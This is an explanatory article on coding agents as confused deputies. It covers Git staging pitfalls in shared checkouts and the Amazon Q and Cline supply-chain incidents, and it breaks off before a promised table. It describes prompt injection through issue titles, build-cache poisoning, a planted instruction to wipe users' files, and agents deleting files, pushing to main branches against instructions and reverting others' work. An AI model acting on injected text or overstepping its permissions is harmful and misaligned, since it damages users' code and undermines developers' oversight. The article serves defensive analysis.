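# Coding agents as confused deputies: how an agent's right to commit, push and deploy can carry changes it did not make

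## What a confused deputy is, and how a coding agent becomes one

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for a party that lacks it. The term comes from 1980s operating-system research. Security researchers have since applied it to web browsers, file servers and, more recently, coding agents.

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to carry out a task a user has set in plain language. Many coding agents can also record changes in the project's history, send them to a shared server and, in some setups, trigger the release of a new version to customers.

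A coding agent usually shares its workspace with other agents, build tools, automated jobs and people, which leave edits, cached files and settings there. An *ambient change* is a change left in the workspace that the agent did not make and that nobody asked it to publish. If the agent publishes one anyway, it is *laundering* the change, which goes out with the name and rights of the agent or its user, and the record doesn't show where it came from. Whether laundering also makes the agent a confused deputy depends on what the party that made the change could have done without the agent.

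### The compiler at Tymshare

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, named the problem with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Any user could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its programmers made the compiler write them to a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT. The compiler needed a special permission to do this, the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.

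The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with its debugging output, and Tymshare lost them.

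Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the output code was written before the name SYSX existed, and some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL in particular, but somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler the license, even though nobody had changed the faulty lines. Similarly, an agent that commits whatever it finds in a directory is fairly harmless until somebody gives it the right to push.

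Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the license. The programmers meant the compiler to use the license for the statistics and the user's own rights for the debugging output, but a request to open a file had no field for specifying which to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program pick one before opening a file. With it, the compiler could have tried to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority alone, and the request would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files had permissions. Hardy once wrote out all the conditions under which a program could open a file and counted fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

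### Ambient authority, access lists and capabilities

Some of the vocabulary for what went wrong came later. In 2003 Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, defined *ambient authority* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for the right person. Opening a file in Unix works like this. The program supplies a name without indicating which right it means to use, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

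An access control list is the usual way to manage such rights: each resource has a list of who may do what with it. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. Both can be shown in a table with users down the side and resources along the top, where an access list is a column and a user's capabilities are a row. Miller and colleagues objected that the table makes the two look interchangeable because it leaves out which way the references point. An access list is stored with the resource and refers to users, so a program has to get the resource's name from somewhere else. The name and the permission therefore come from separate sources, which at Tymshare were the user and the license, and are combined only when the program opens the file.

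Capabilities close that gap by combining a file's name with the permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to the statistics file from the start. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the file where it should go. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, and the text "(SYSX)BILL" alone would not let the compiler open the file.

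A stricter access list would have limited the damage without removing the confusion. The company could have saved the billing records by letting the compiler write to the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. But Hardy pointed out that the statistics file needs protection too. Because the compiler must be able to write there, a user could still name (SYSX)STAT as the output file and ruin the statistics.

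The main objection to capabilities is that they protect a system only if it implements them correctly and the deputy uses the right one. The protection fails if a program can forge a capability or a bug leaks one to the wrong party. Miller and colleagues conceded the second point. A compiler that holds one capability for its own records and another from the user still has to use each for its purpose, and a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can become a confused deputy again. Hardy also warned that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms got more of the drawbacks of both than the benefits.

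In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk demonstrated a more serious limit in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proving that capabilities cannot stop every confused deputy, even in a very small programming language. One of their counterexamples resembles a coding agent's situation. The attacker may write to one storage location but not to a second. The deputy may write to the second, and its program copies the contents of the first into it. The attacker puts 42 in the first location, the deputy runs, and 42 ends up in the second. The deputy used the correct capability on the correct object, for the purpose its programmer intended, but the attacker supplied the content.

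Rajani and colleagues also worked out when capabilities are enough. Roughly, the deputy must never hold a reference to the sensitive location, a restriction they call "extremely strong". An agent whose job includes pushing to a branch can't meet it, because the agent needs a reference to that branch. This matters for PORTICO and ZTAC, which bring capabilities to coding agents. Full provenance tracking does stop every attack in the 2016 model. The system labels each value with the least trusted party that influenced it, directly or through the program's choices, and refuses to write a low-trust value to a high-trust location. However, it also halts some harmless programs, including ones that no attacker has touched.

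### A formal test

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the confused deputy to four conditions. Write a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation *o* on a resource *r*. A user *U* and a deputy *D* produce a confused deputy when:

1. *U* does not have the privilege (*o*, *r*);
2. *D* does have it;
3. *U* sends *D* a request;
4. as a consequence of the request, *D* performs *o* on *r*.

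In the Tymshare case, *o* is writing and *r* is the billing file. The user could not write to the file, but the compiler could. The user named the file in a request, and the compiler wrote to it. The four conditions don't depend on motive, so they would also have been met if the user had typed the file's name by accident.

The conditions alone are too broad. Suppose a stranger sends a correction to an open-source project, and a maintainer reads it and adds it. The maintainer used write access that the stranger lacked, and did so at the stranger's request, but nobody would call the maintainer confused. Gallo partly addresses this by asking whether the requester had the right to *cause* the action, which is broader than the right to perform it. A customer cannot move money between banks but may cause a payment, so a payment gateway that moves the money is doing legitimate work for the customer.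 When the compiler writes its own statistics, it acts on its own behalf, so the user's rights are irrelevant. With these cases excluded, a deputy is confused when it applies its authority to a target that the requester chose, for an action that the requester had no right to cause.

The stranger had no right to cause a merge either, so the definition needs a way to exempt the maintainer. Rajani and colleagues let a deputy declare that it is acting for another party on purpose, which they call endorsement, and their definition then exempts that part of the program. The maintainer who read the correction endorsed it, but an agent that committed a stray file without looking at it did not. The definition does not distinguish careful endorsements from careless ones. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of agents in general, that the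 same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what it was for.

### From an edit to a running program

Applying the test requires knowing who can do what between an edit and a release. Most projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a set of files. The files and their history form a repository, and a branch is a named line of versions within it. GitHub is a service that hosts shared copies of repositories. A change typically passes through six steps.

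| Step | What happens | Who may act | What the record names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working tree | A process edits the copy of the files on disk | Anything that can write to the directory | No author |
| Index | A process stages content for the next commit | Anything that can write to the local repository | No author |
| Commit | Git stores a new version | Anything that can write to the local repository | An author and a committer, from local settings |
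| Push | Git sends commits to the shared server | An account or token with write access | The account that authenticated |
| Merge | The server joins one branch to another, often the main one | An account with merge rights, after any approval the rules demand | The merging account and any approvers |
| Deployment | A workflow builds and releases the code | The automation service, with the workflow's credentials | The commit and whatever started the run |

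The first three steps happen on one machine, and none of them requires a password. Ambient changes usually get in here, and which ones get in depends on the form of the commit command. According to the Git manual, a plain `git commit` records the whole index, including anything another process has staged. `git commit -a` first stages all modifications and deletions in files that Git already tracks, so it includes other processes' edits to those files but not new, untracked files. If the agent lists particular files, Git leaves out anything staged for other files and records the listed ones as they are on disk. This is the narrowest of the three forms, but it still records each file whole, including any edit another process made to a different function in that file a minute earlier.

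The names on a commit are weak evidence of who made the change. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it, so when the maintainer adds the stranger's correction, both get credit. But Git takes both names from environment variables or configuration files, and according to its manual they have no effect on authentication. Any process that runs the commit command can supply any name. In practice few do, and an agent that commits someone else's edit will by default put its own name or its user's on it.

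The push is the first step at which a server checks an identity. GitHub ties pushes and merges to authenticated users and shows them in a log (*Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*). The pusher need not be the author or committer of anything in the push, so the log is good evidence of whose credentials sent the commits but very little evidence of who wrote them.

Branch protection is a set of rules that block a merge until certain conditions are met, which can include a second person's approval. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can require approval from the code's designated owners, and can require that someone other than the last pusher approve the latest push. After the merge, a workflow may run. A workflow is a file in the repository that tells an automation service which commands to run to test, build, release or deploy the code. It often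 has credentials that no author, reviewer or agent holds, such as the key to a production server, and it uses them on whatever the branch contains.

Each step from the commit onward therefore looks like the copying program of Rajani and colleagues, because it copies content from one place to another that fewer parties can write to.

The agent's rights along this path come from one or more of three sources. The first is the developer's login. An agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under that login and can use everything it can, including saved keys for GitHub. Miller and colleagues observed that access-list systems in practice sort programs by user account. The operating system therefore cannot distinguish the agent from its user, or one agent from another. The second source is a token, a string that a service accepts in place of a password and that can limit its holder to certain operations.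 A token may belong to a person or to an application that stands for the agent. If it belongs to a person, that person's name appears as the pusher. The third source is a workflow, which gives its credentials to any agent that starts inside it.

The Tymshare compiler had two sources of authority. Gallo notes that an agent can hold service credentials, user tokens and separate permissions for each tool at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that an action may involve four separate parties: the user who asks for it, the model that picks it, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. A push command has no field to specify which of these parties the push is made for.

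### Gained privilege and lost attribution

Gallo's third condition fits ambient changes badly, because a process that leaves an edited file in a directory makes no request. The request comes from the user, who has the right to tell the agent to commit and push its work. But the pushed content includes changes that nobody with publishing rights chose.

The definition that Rajani and colleagues use doesn't require a request. Consider a project's main branch and some other party. There is no confused-deputy attack on the branch if either the party's actions don't affect what ends up there or the party could have put the same content there itself. If neither condition holds and nobody endorsed the content, the agent is a confused deputy. The paper is about attackers, but neither condition depends on malice, and a misbehaving build tool can meet neither.

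Suppose a test tool runs in a sandbox that lets it write to the project directory but gives it no credentials for the server. The tool rewrites a settings file, and an agent working in the same directory commits everything and pushes. The tool has now changed the branch, which it could not have done alone. This is *gained privilege*, and it makes the agent a confused deputy in the full sense. If a workflow deploys the branch, the tool's edit also runs with the workflow's credentials, which neither the tool nor the agent had.

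Suppose that one developer has two agent sessions open, A and B, under the same login and with the same saved key. B edits a file, and A commits and pushes that edit along with its own work. B could have pushed the edit without A, so the second clause holds and nobody has gained any privilege. But the commit history is now misleading, because B's edit sits under a message about A's task, where a reviewer will not expect it. Anyone who later undoes A's commit will also undo B's work. This is *lost attribution*, which can cause serious problems but needs a different remedy. Taking away rights does little good when both sessions hold them properly. A record of which session wrote which lines would help here, whereas in the sandbox case it would reveal the breach without preventing it.

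A shared login does not guarantee equal rights. If the developer has confined B to a sandbox without network access, B cannot push, so A's push does add privilege even though both run as the same operating-system user. The case is harder if the developer only told B, in its instructions, not to push, because B is then able to push but not permitted to. Under the 2016 definition, A's push adds nothing, because B could have pushed. Gallo's test is based on privileges, so its answer depends on whether an unenforced instruction can remove a privilege, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

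The answer can also change from one step to the next. Two developers may both be able to push to a working branch when only one of them can merge into the main branch. If the other developer's edit ends up under that person's name on the working branch, only its attribution is wrong. But if a reviewer then approves the edit because of that name, it reaches the main branch, where its real author could not have put it alone. GitHub's rule requiring a second approver has the same weakness, since it compares the approving account with the account that pushed, and the pushing account may have had nothing to do with writing the change.

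## Several agents in one working directory: commits that carry someone else's edits

Ambient changes can arise without an attacker or a misbehaving tool. Some developers run several coding agents on a project at once, and it's easiest to start them all in the same directory. Each agent then edits, stages and commits files that the others may be working on. The agents usually share one login and can all push, so the typical result is lost attribution, but one agent can also publish another's unfinished work.

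### How one index mixes several agents' work

Git keeps one index for each checkout (a working copy of the repository's files), so all sessions in a checkout share it. The index normally holds one version of each file and doesn't record which session staged it or who wrote which line. When an agent runs `git add` on a file, Git stages the whole file as it currently is on disk, including lines that other agents wrote. `git add -A` stages every changed, new or deleted file in the repository, except new files covered by the project's ignore rules.

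*I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* explains that `git add` adds to whatever is already in the index, so an agent that stages two files and runs a plain `git commit` also commits anything another agent staged earlier.

Kumar warns in *git commit -- file.go Doesn't Limit Scope. It Does the Opposite* that naming the file in the commit command can make this problem worse. `git add` and `git diff` act only on the file they are given, and people and language models expect `git commit` to behave the same way. The title overstates the problem a little, because this is still the narrowest form of the command. But it commits every change in the named file, even if the agent has staged only some of them.

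Suppose agents A and B are both editing `orders.py`. A raises a timeout on line 10, and B rewords an error message on line 80. Both have saved their edits, and A commits first. The contents of A's commit depend on the commands A uses and on what B has already staged. `git add -p` lets an agent stage selected edits instead of a whole file.

| What happens before and during A's commit | What the first commit records | What is left for B to commit |
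|---|---|---|
| A runs `git add orders.py`, then `git commit` | Lines 10 and 80 | Nothing |
| A runs `git add -A`, then `git commit` | Lines 10 and 80, plus every other change in the directory that Git doesn't ignore | Nothing |
| A stages only line 10 with `git add -p`, then runs `git commit` | Line 10 | Line 80 |
| A stages only line 10 with `git add -p`, then runs `git commit -- orders.py` | Lines 10 and 80 | Nothing |
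| B stages line 80, A stages line 10 with `git add -p`, then A runs `git commit` | Lines 10 and 80 | Nothing |

Only the third sequence gives the right result. In the others, when B later tries to commit, Git reports that there is nothing to commit, because the file on disk already matches the latest commit. B's new error message is in the history, but under a commit message about a timeout. If B then rewords the error message again, B's commit will show only the change from its first rewording to its second.

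No form of the commit command is safe in every case. If both agents have staged lines in the same file, neither a plain commit nor one with a file name can separate their edits, because the index holds a single version of the file that contains both.

A checkout also has only one current branch, so agents' work can get mixed up even when no single commit contains edits from more than one of them. EClawbot Official, in *How my AI dev squad almost shipped each other's commits*, describes a team of bots that shared one checkout. One bot had switched the checkout to its own feature branch and left it there. The author then created a new branch for a small fix to a web page's styling. Git starts a new branch from the checkout's current commit, so the new branch already contained the bot's unfinished work.

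The author noticed this before pushing by listing the commits that were not yet on the server's main branch. Otherwise, the pull request (a proposal to merge one branch into another) would have included both pieces of work under a title about styling. A reviewer could still have told them apart because they were in separate commits, but a "squash" merge, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one, would have removed that separation.

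### What users have reported

The published accounts of such mistakes are individual reports by people who noticed a problem. They show what can happen but not how often. Some of the writers, including Kumar and EClawbot Official, also have products to promote.

Kumar ran ten agents against one checkout of a business-software project. The agents used `git add -p` to stage their own edits and then named the files when committing, as in the fourth row of the table. One commit absorbed changelog entries that two other agents had written. Another absorbed five sets of build commands that a different agent had written in the Makefile. Every line ended up in the latest version, but `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, now pointed to the wrong agent for the absorbed lines.

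File moves also caused problems in the same project, because Git stages a move as a deletion at the old path and an addition at the new one. One agent had staged a move when a second agent ran a plain commit for a different task, and that commit included the staged deletion. In the project's worst run, 6 of 14 commits that closed a task left out the deletion half of a move.

People make the same mistake. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing* describes how its author warned an agent, in written instructions, to inspect the index before every commit because other agents might be using the repository. A few minutes later, the author added two files in that repository and committed them without checking. The commit also included 32 file deletions that two other agents had staged as part of unfinished work. The author lost nothing, because the content of those files was already safe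 elsewhere. If a replacement file had still been missing, the commit would have removed the old version too early. The two agents had the right to make those deletions, but neither had decided to commit them yet.

Another developer had ten sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, open on one repository. One script staged each file after the agent edited it, and another committed whatever was staged when a session ended. One night the shared index lost its contents, and the first script then staged a single file. A Git commit records a complete snapshot of the project, so Git treated every file missing from the index as deleted. The resulting commit removed more than 870 files.

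A third script had a language model write the commit message, which described the change as a routine removal of old logs and project files. The message accurately described the commit but made an accident look deliberate. The developer restored everything from the previous version. The suspected cause, reconstructed only from session logs, was two sessions writing to the index at once. No session had chosen to delete the files, so the deletion could not have been traced to an author through a record of which agent wrote which line.

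An account that Karakun published involves even less sharing. A developer asked Claude Code for a script to tidy a build configuration file, and the agent accidentally ran the script for real while testing it. The script copied two repositories from the server, damaged the configuration in both and pushed the result to their main branches.

The agent then tried to undo the damage, using copies that contained only the latest commit. Git had no earlier version, so it treated that commit as the one that had created every file, and undoing it staged all of them for deletion. The agent committed and pushed without checking what was staged, which deleted 151 files from one main branch and 723 from the other. One push also started a production deployment, but the build failed and the hosting service kept the old site running. The agent restored both branches from full copies before it told the developer.

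The agent published staged content it had not read, using the credentials of a user who had asked only for a script. A summary of the staged changes would have shown the deletions before the commit. The deletions were not ambient changes in the strict sense, because no other agent's edits were involved.

### Checking before a commit or a push

The easiest remedy is to make the agent inspect the index before it commits. Kumar uses a script that refuses to commit a named file that has unstaged edits. This prevents the mistake in the fourth row of the table, but not the one in the fifth, where B has already staged its line.

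Kumar also compares the files in the finished commit with the files the agent meant to commit. This comparison uses only file names, so it can catch a stray file but not a stray edit inside an expected one. The commit that absorbed two agents' changelog entries would have passed, because the agent meant to commit the changelog. For such files, it is better to give each agent a separate changelog file and have a single step combine them later.

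Reading the staged changes is more reliable, and *I told a sub-agent to check before committing* recommends it. But an agent has to know which lines it wrote, which becomes harder in a long session with many edits. Another agent can also stage something between the check and the commit. Binding an approved commit to its exact staged content could close that gap. Somebody also has to run the check every time, and the same account reports skipping it on a two-file documentation change because the change seemed low-risk.

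Limits on pushing can contain the damage when a bad commit gets through. Karakun's account puts branch protection first, because the server then refuses a direct push to the main branch whether it comes from an agent or from a script the agent started. But the agent pushes with the developer's credentials, so any block or exemption applies to both of them. Separating them requires a different account for the agent, which would also keep the developer's name off the agent's pushes.

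For personal projects, the developer wrote a script that Git runs before each push. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both set identifying environment variables for every command they start. If the script finds one of those variables, it refuses certain pushes, such as direct ones to the main branch. In 18 trial runs of a simulated emergency, no agent pushed to the main branch. An agent could still bypass the script by clearing the variable or telling Git to skip the check, so it guards against mistakes more than against deliberate evasion.

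Neither limit would have corrected the authorship in Kumar's project. An agent could still put someone else's edit in its own commit, push it to a working branch and open a pull request. A reviewer could then notice, but only if the edit looked out of place.

### Telling the agent to leave other changes alone

AI companies can also address the problem in the instructions they give the model at the start of every session. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) reproduces the instructions for Codex, which say that if the directory already contains changes the agent did not make, it must not revert them unless the user asks. It should ignore those in unrelated files and work around those in files it has recently edited. But if unexpected changes appear while the agent is working, it must "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed."

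These rules address a problem reported on OpenAI's forum. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user complained that Codex restored files to the previous commit as a form of "clean up" whenever somebody else changed them while it was working, and said this was repeatable. Another participant suggested giving the agent its own branch and merging its work through pull requests.

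However, the instructions are mostly about losing work and say much less about publishing it. An agent that runs `git add -A` and commits everything has obeyed the first rule, because it has reverted nothing. *Preserve Unowned Work*, a short guide to working with agents, covers this case by adding the verb "absorb": "Do not overwrite, revert, or absorb changes you did not make." The Codex instructions also describe existing changes as "made by the user", which is often false when several agents share a directory. An agent working from that assumption has less reason to keep the changes out of a commit made for the user.

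The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* keeps the stop rule and adds two more restrictions. The agent must not amend a commit unless the user asks, or use destructive commands such as `git reset --hard` without a request or approval. The restriction on amending matters in a shared checkout because amending replaces the latest commit, which may belong to another agent. But the prompt also includes instructions to have a "bias to action" and not to end a turn with clarifying questions unless "truly blocked". An unrelated edit by another agent rarely blocks anything, so the model has to decide which instruction takes priority.

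By GPT-5.5, OpenAI appears to have resolved the conflict by having the agent keep working. In a copy of that model's Codex prompt that circulated online, the model is to assume that unfamiliar changes came from the user or from generated output. It should ignore changes unrelated to its task, work with those that affect it, and ask only if they make the task impossible. That passage no longer contains the stop rule, but the prompt file for the older GPT-5-Codex model still does in a copy of a 2026 Codex release stored by Tech Dev Notes.

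OpenAI's more recent advice to developers goes further. A suggested prompt in *Using GPT-6.2* tells the model to proceed on its own, creating separate checkouts and resolving merge conflicts as needed, unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. The prompt shows that OpenAI regards unnecessary stopping as a problem worth correcting, but it is optional text for people building their own applications, so it isn't evidence of the instructions Codex itself gives the model.

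There are good practical reasons to drop the stop rule. With ten agents in one directory, unexpected changes appear all the time, and an agent that followed the rule literally would hardly get anything done. Codex also has a mode for unattended runs in which it is never allowed to ask for approval, so asking how to proceed is of little use there. But the newer wording does not solve the committing problem, since an agent can "work with" someone else's edit and then publish it.

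Even a strict rule about unexpected changes works only if the agent notices them, and an agent that read a file ten minutes ago may still be working from its earlier copy. Coding benchmarks usually leave this situation out because they assume that the agent works alone. In SWE-Touch, a benchmark built by Tan and colleagues, a developer edits relevant code while the agent is working. *SWE-Touch and the Shared Workspace Problem* (2026) calls the results "sobering" when those edits conflict with the task.

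Agents also sometimes override rules they have read. The developer in Karakun's account told an agent to use pull requests instead of pushing to the main branch, then simulated an emergency in which a bad commit had stopped production. The agent pushed directly in 2 of 7 runs. Both pushes were correct repairs. The sample is small, and the rule differs somewhat from the one discussed here, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a written instruction alone.

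### Giving each agent its own worktree

A Git worktree is an additional checkout of the same repository, with its own files, current branch and index. If A and B each have one in the `orders.py` example, A's copy contains only the new timeout and B's only the new error message, so even `git add -A` stages only the agent's own edit. Git can then merge the two commits automatically because they change lines far apart. Kumar and EClawbot Official recommend this arrangement, and Claude Code and Codex can create worktrees themselves.

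According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, when a user of the Codex app starts a worktree from a branch with uncommitted changes, the app copies those changes into it. If another agent made them, the new agent begins with an ambient change in a directory meant to be private. Claude Code avoids this by default because it starts new worktrees from the main branch on the server. The agent may then lack unpushed work that its task depends on, but the user can choose to start from the current local commit instead.

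Separating the agents' files also does not separate their authority. The agents still run under the same login, so each can use the developer's saved keys and push to the same server. According to Anthropic, if a Claude Code user approves a command in one worktree and chooses not to be asked again, the approval usually applies in every other worktree of that repository and remains after the first one is removed. Users can also have Claude Code copy files that Git ignores into each new worktree. These often include `.env`, which commonly holds passwords and access keys.

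To keep each agent inside its worktree, Claude Code blocks edits aimed at the main checkout and commands that run there or redirect Git to it. But Anthropic acknowledges that these checks do not track which files a shell command writes. So an ordinary copy command can still change a file in the main checkout, unless the user's permission or sandbox settings prevent it.

Worktrees share the repository's history and much of its configuration. Git's configuration can name programs to run when Git writes files to disk, so a setting left by one session could cause a program to run when another session creates a worktree. Claude Code now skips such programs when it creates a worktree because, according to Anthropic, anything able to write to the repository, including Claude, could have added them.

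Shared history can also weaken a safeguard against overwriting other people's commits. A forced push replaces a branch on the server, but with the option `--force-with-lease`, Git rejects the push if the branch has moved since the local repository last recorded its position. The developer in Karakun's account found that fetching from the server alone satisfies this check, even if nobody has incorporated the new commits. In a test, the push went through and discarded two of them. Worktrees share the recorded position, so one agent's fetch can make the check pass for another. Adding `--force-if-includes` prevents this by requiring that the local branch has incorporated the server's latest commit.

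One Claude Code user reported that subagents (agents that another agent starts for part of a task) deleted other agents' files three times in two days, even though each subagent had its own worktree. In the first case, the subagent was supposed to add three test files but also deleted 22 other files, including a 406-line production module. The second case removed 34 files. The user suspected that the worktrees had started from an old version of the project and that the agents had then staged everything with `git add -A`.

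That explanation is incomplete. Git compares a commit with the version it was built on, so a file missing from that version wouldn't appear as a deletion. Whatever the cause, the deletions reached the main line through a merge that nobody had checked for deletions. A separate worktree gives the agent a private index, but the agent can still stage the wrong changes there.

The everyday drawbacks of worktrees are more predictable. Each worktree needs its own installed dependencies and build files, which OpenAI warns can take up a lot of disk space. Git allows a branch to be checked out in only one worktree at a time, so a developer who wants to test an agent's branch in the main checkout has to free it from the agent's worktree first or copy the changes across. The Codex app can copy the changes in two ways. "Overwrite" makes the destination match the source, which can discard work that was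 only at the destination. "Apply" keeps the destination's history and brings over the code changes without their commits, so the names and messages on those commits are not copied.

Separate worktrees also make unfinished changes harder to see. Kumar generally prefers worktrees but still keeps all the agents in one checkout, so that the coordinating agent can see everyone's unfinished changes in one place. If A renames a function in `orders.py` while B adds a new call to it further down, B's next test in a shared directory would probably fail and reveal the problem. In separate worktrees, both agents' tests pass, and Git may merge the two branches without reporting a conflict because the edits are on different lines. The combined program then calls a function that no longer exists.

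*When Agents Collide* (2026), which summarises a study of 33,596 pull requests, distinguishes this kind of failure from the conflicts that Git can detect. Git stops when it can't combine two sets of edits as text, but not when the combined code fails to build, or builds and passes its tests but behaves incorrectly. The study measured only textual conflicts, so its numbers leave out the kinds that are easiest to miss. A project that uses worktrees therefore has to build and test the merged result, and somebody still has to check whether the two changes make sense together.

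That somebody may be another agent, especially if its prompt tells it to resolve merge conflicts by itself. It then has to choose between two agents' edits or write new lines that reconcile them. Git attributes new lines to whoever made the merge commit, even if most of the content came from the other two agents. Keeping the original authors visible after that requires a record of who wrote each line.

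## Amazon Q and Cline: official releases that shipped an outsider's change

Outsiders got their changes into official releases of two coding agents, Amazon's Q Developer in July 2025 and Cline in February 2026. Unlike an agent that shares a developer's login, these outsiders had no right to publish under either project's name.

### Amazon Q: a build that leaked its token

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, develops the extension in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can open a pull request there, but merging it requires write access.

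CodeBuild, AWS's service for building and testing software, had that access. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), CodeBuild's configuration for the extension contained an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token, which allowed more than the job needed. An outsider obtained the token and used it to commit malicious code to the extension's repository. AWS's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

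In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) explained how the outsider got the token. CodeBuild could start a build automatically when somebody opened a pull request. The build ran the pull request's code in an environment that held the token, so the code could read the token from memory. The token was useful to the outsider because it could write to the repository, which was already public to read. AWS named two affected repositories but did not specify what else the token allowed. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, asked in The Stack, a technology news site, whether the token covered all of AWS's code on GitHub.

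Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the dates from public GitHub records. The outsider committed the code on July 13, 2025, and AWS released it on July 17. AWS removed the code late on July 18 (UTC) and released a clean version, 1.85.0, a few hours later. That was about 31 hours after the bad release. Part of the change sat outside the main branch, and the build fetched it while packaging the extension. A reviewer who read only the main branch would have seen the download but not its contents.

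The planted code was supposed to start the Q agent on the user's computer with an instruction, quoted in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, to delete the user's files and cloud resources. If it had worked, the agent would have become a deputy too, using each user's rights on the outsider's behalf. But in the release itself, the deputy was an ordinary build process that shipped the coding agent, and no language model decided to commit or publish anything.

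iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reported that AWS at first said the code had not affected end users. AWS later acknowledged that 1.84.0 had delivered the code to users, but said a syntax error had prevented it from running. *CodeBreach*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, gives a slightly different account, in which the code ran on users' machines and then failed. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist quoted by The Stack, doubted that AWS could know nobody was harmed, because the planted instruction told the agent to log its deletions only on the user's own machine. That is a fair objection to any claim based on monitoring, but AWS based its claim on the code, and a syntax error would have stopped the code on every machine.

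The outsider told 404 Media that a simple pull request had been enough to gain access. Zenity Labs quotes the outsider's boast that Amazon handed over "admin credentials on a silver platter" after a pull request in late June, but it found no June activity from the account that later made the malicious commits. The outsider could have used another account, so this is weak evidence against the story. AWS's explanation is consistent with the pull request claim and doesn't require anyone to have granted access deliberately.

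### Cline: an issue, a cache and a nightly release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that users can install as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, read and responded to each new issue (a public bug report or request). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.

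The title of each issue went straight into the agent's prompt. This left the agent open to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the material it reads as if they came from its user. Other projects' agents have had the same weakness.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the agent's workflow could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not push code or publish releases. However, it shared a build cache with the workflow that released a new test version of Cline every night. A build cache stores files, such as the packages a program depends on, so that later builds don't have to download or generate them again. At the time, GitHub let any workflow running on a repository's main branch write to the shared cache.

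In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explained how an outsider could exploit this arrangement. Text in an issue could lead the agent to run the outsider's code, which could replace files in the cache. That night, the release workflow would restore the altered files and run them with access to the credentials for publishing Cline. The files could send those credentials to the outsider. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) had described the cache weakness almost two years earlier.

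Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But anyone with the nightly credentials could publish a production release without that approval. The two main registries for editor extensions tie a credential to the publisher, not to a particular extension, and Cline's nightly and production command-line programs were versions of the same npm package.

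Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but someone else had probably already used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an issue that an unknown account had opened on January 28 (UTC). Khan denies owning the account. The attacker probably found the technique in a public copy of the repository where Khan had tested it.

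Khan had also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly releases between January 31 and February 3, which suggested that someone had altered the cache. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker took the npm token. The route through the issue and the cache is the best-supported explanation, but it is partly an inference.

Cline began replacing its credentials on February 9 but deleted the wrong npm token. It checked the result on a management page that did not show the exposed token and so listed no active ones. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

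On February 17, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reported roughly 4,000 downloads. Deprecation only warns people not to use a version, and Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that npm still offered 2.3.0 afterwards.

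Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, and the only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, during installation. Likhith considered this a serious danger because OpenClaw can run permanently in the background with broad access to the computer. Plate pointed out that the script didn't start that background service, and thought the attack looked more like a prank. Plate's reading fits the contents of the package better, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

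### Applying the test to each step

The table follows both incidents from the outsider's first contribution to the release.

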